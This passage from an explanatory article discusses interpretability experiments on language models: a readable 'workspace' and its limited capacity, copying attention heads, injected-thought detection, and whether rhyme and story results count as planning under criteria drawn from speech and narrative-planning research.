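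Suppression did less damage to stories. When the ten directions were removed only in the first third of the workspace layers, the model's stories contained less language about what experiences feel like, but their quality fell only slightly. A model may be able to write a passable story without much of this content. This result is hard to compare with the sonnets because the suppression was milder.

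Some attention heads help keep the content available to later text, though most ordinary predictions don't depend on them. The researchers used the heads' weights to select the 1% in these layers that were best at copying word directions from one token to another. After they ablated these heads, 67% of the lens's top 25 words remained in the worst-affected layers, compared with 86% after ablating random heads. The most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. In another test, the researchers injected a word direction while the model read the prompt and then asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The model named the injected word in 54% of trials with these heads intact, but in only 9% with them ablated.

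### How much this resembles working memory

The number of active directions overstates the workspace's capacity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were readable at a time, and only one or two in any layer. Older words dropped out as new ones arrived. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words on the list were readable by the time the model had read the first few. The model seems to have represented the category, which made all its members readable, rather than remembering 80 separate words.

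These limits look like those of human working memory, but a word that drops out of the readable content is still in the cache, so a head can retrieve it later. When asked for the third word on the list, the model can look it up, while a person who has lost it from working memory may be unable to recover it.

Dehaene and Naccache find many parallels between the model's workspace and the human one, including limited capacity and a role in deliberate reasoning, but also important differences. Activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops between areas. A transformer has no such loops and passes information through its layers once per token, although the layers work in sequence and each written token feeds into the next step. Dehaene and Naccache also describe a preliminary experiment on holding information over a delay. The first word of each sequence determined the last (if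 "violin" came first, "river" always came last), and the number of words in between varied. Suppressing the workspace made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was long, but not when there was no gap. If this result holds up, keeping an association active across a gap may depend on the workspace, even though the first word remains in the cache.

Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, a group of philosophers and researchers who study possible consciousness in AI systems, accept parts of the claim. They find strong evidence that certain representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, but are less sure that these form a single connected system. The representations might instead become available and affect later computation through several independent mechanisms. The evidence about copying heads doesn't settle which is true, because it consists of averages over many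 word directions, and each head might carry only some of them.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, prefers to describe the findings as a working memory for intermediate results. His group reproduced the main findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but not those on poetry and arithmetic. He thinks experimental error or the model's weaker abilities could explain the failed replications. Swapping intermediate facts had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, with closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The independent evidence is therefore stronger for a general working memory than for one that holds planned rhymes.

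### Planning in speech and in stories

In research on speech, planning means preparing words before saying them. In Willem Levelt's influential book *Speaking* (1989), a speaker decides what to convey, chooses words and a grammatical structure, and works out the sounds, while checking the result for mistakes. These stages overlap, so people often begin a sentence before they know how it will end.

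Slips of the tongue give some idea of how far ahead speakers prepare. Someone who says "I'm writing a mother to my letter" must have had "mother" ready several words early. Other slips show that speakers make some choices late. The linguist Victoria Fromkin recorded a speaker who meant to say "an eating marathon" but said "a meeting arathon". The speaker used "a", which fits "meeting", so the choice of article came after the "m" had moved. Speakers therefore choose between "a" and "an" in one of the last stages of planning speech. By this standard, a model that writes "an" because "accountant" comes next is preparing only a very short way ahead, though the same choice counts as planning in people.

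Planning a story usually means something more demanding. *Narrative Planning* (Riedl and Young, 2010) describes a program that takes a starting situation and an outcome chosen by the author, and searches for events that lead from one to the other. When an event requires some condition, the program looks for an earlier event that brings that condition about. It must also make the characters' actions believable by giving each character a goal and a reason for having it. In one story, the outcome is that King Jafar is married to Jasmine and a genie is dead. The plot needs a knight called Aladdin to fetch the genie's lamp, but the program must also give Aladdin a reason to fetch it, such as an order from his king. If a partial plot can't be completed, the program goes back and tries another.

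Together, these uses suggest four criteria for planning:

1. The system represents a goal.
2. It chooses steps because they lead to that goal.
3. It compares alternatives.
4. It revises the plan if something blocks it.

Riedl and Young's program meets all four. People often speak without weighing alternatives, so a model could plan the way speakers do without comparing alternatives.

### Applying the criteria to language models

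There is good evidence that language models represent a goal when writing rhyming verse. Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" at the line break, and changing that representation changed how the next line ended. In the larger Qwen-3 models, though, the information that controlled the ending was mostly a rhyme sound, which many words could satisfy. That is closer to a condition on the last word than to a chosen word. In longer stories, probes have found information about the kind of event that comes next, but researchers haven't shown that a model represents a specific later event and works towards it.

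Hanna and Ameisen use "backward planning" to mean choosing steps that lead to the goal. Examples are writing "an" before "accountant", "like a starving" before "rabbit", and "morning" before "light". The small path-finding model also chose each point because it led to the goal. The steps in the written examples are at most a few words long, but in a story, a single step towards the ending could be a whole scene.

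There is less evidence that language models compare alternatives. Claude had both "rabbit" and "habit" active before writing the second line, and hidden states in route-finding models contained some information about a valid route that the model didn't take, but neither finding shows that the model compared its options. A model gives every next token a probability, so in a weak sense it always has alternatives. A stronger test would check whether the model represents what each option would lead to, and whether changing that representation changes its choice. The chess network comes closer to comparing alternatives, because it represents more than one line of play and uses later moves to choose the current one.

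An experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why it is hard to observe a model comparing options. The model had to choose A or B after learning whether its last choice had made it happy or sad. The prompt mentioned both repeating the last choice and switching, but the Jacobian lens mainly showed the strategy that suited the outcome. Swapping the two strategies in the hidden states reversed the choice, so the model had represented its strategy before answering. However, the lens showed the selected strategy, not how the model weighed the options.

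Researchers have tested revision even less. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", one of Claude's two candidate words, Claude used the other, "habit". Because "habit" was still in place, the model could switch to it without detecting a problem or finding a new solution. Hanna and Ameisen came closer to blocking a plan when they supplied the wrong article. The best models sometimes wrote the expected noun anyway. When the models wrote something else, they may just have been predicting a likely word after "a".

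A better test would wait until a model had settled on a rhyme, then add the next few words of the line so that the planned word no longer made sense. If the model revised its plan, a representation of another suitable rhyme should replace the original one before the end of the line. Swapping this new representation for that of a different word should then change both the ending and the words leading up to it. Written reasoning makes revision easier to observe, because a model can reject an idea in the text and try another, but this doesn't show that the model can revise an unwritten plan.

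### Which words to use

The best argument for applying the term "working memory" to models is that they hold intermediate results they haven't written down, can hold only a few unrelated items this way, and need these results for some kinds of reasoning. The comparison with people has also led to useful experiments, including the word lists and the test with a delay. The best argument for "planning" is that some models choose a later word and adjust the words before it. People do this when they speak, usually without considering several complete sentences, and researchers still call it planning. Refusing to use the word for a model that does the same would hold the model to a higher standard than a speaker.

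Plainer words match what each experiment tested. "Retrieval" describes a head that copies a fact from a distant passage. "Constraint" describes a rhyme sound that limits the ending without selecting a word. "Anticipation" describes a hidden state that makes the next event in a story easier to predict, whether or not the model uses that information. If a researcher says that the model "remembered" a character or "planned" a death, readers may assume that it would keep the memory after the conversation, or find another way to reach the same ending if the character survived. None of these experiments tested whether the model could do either.
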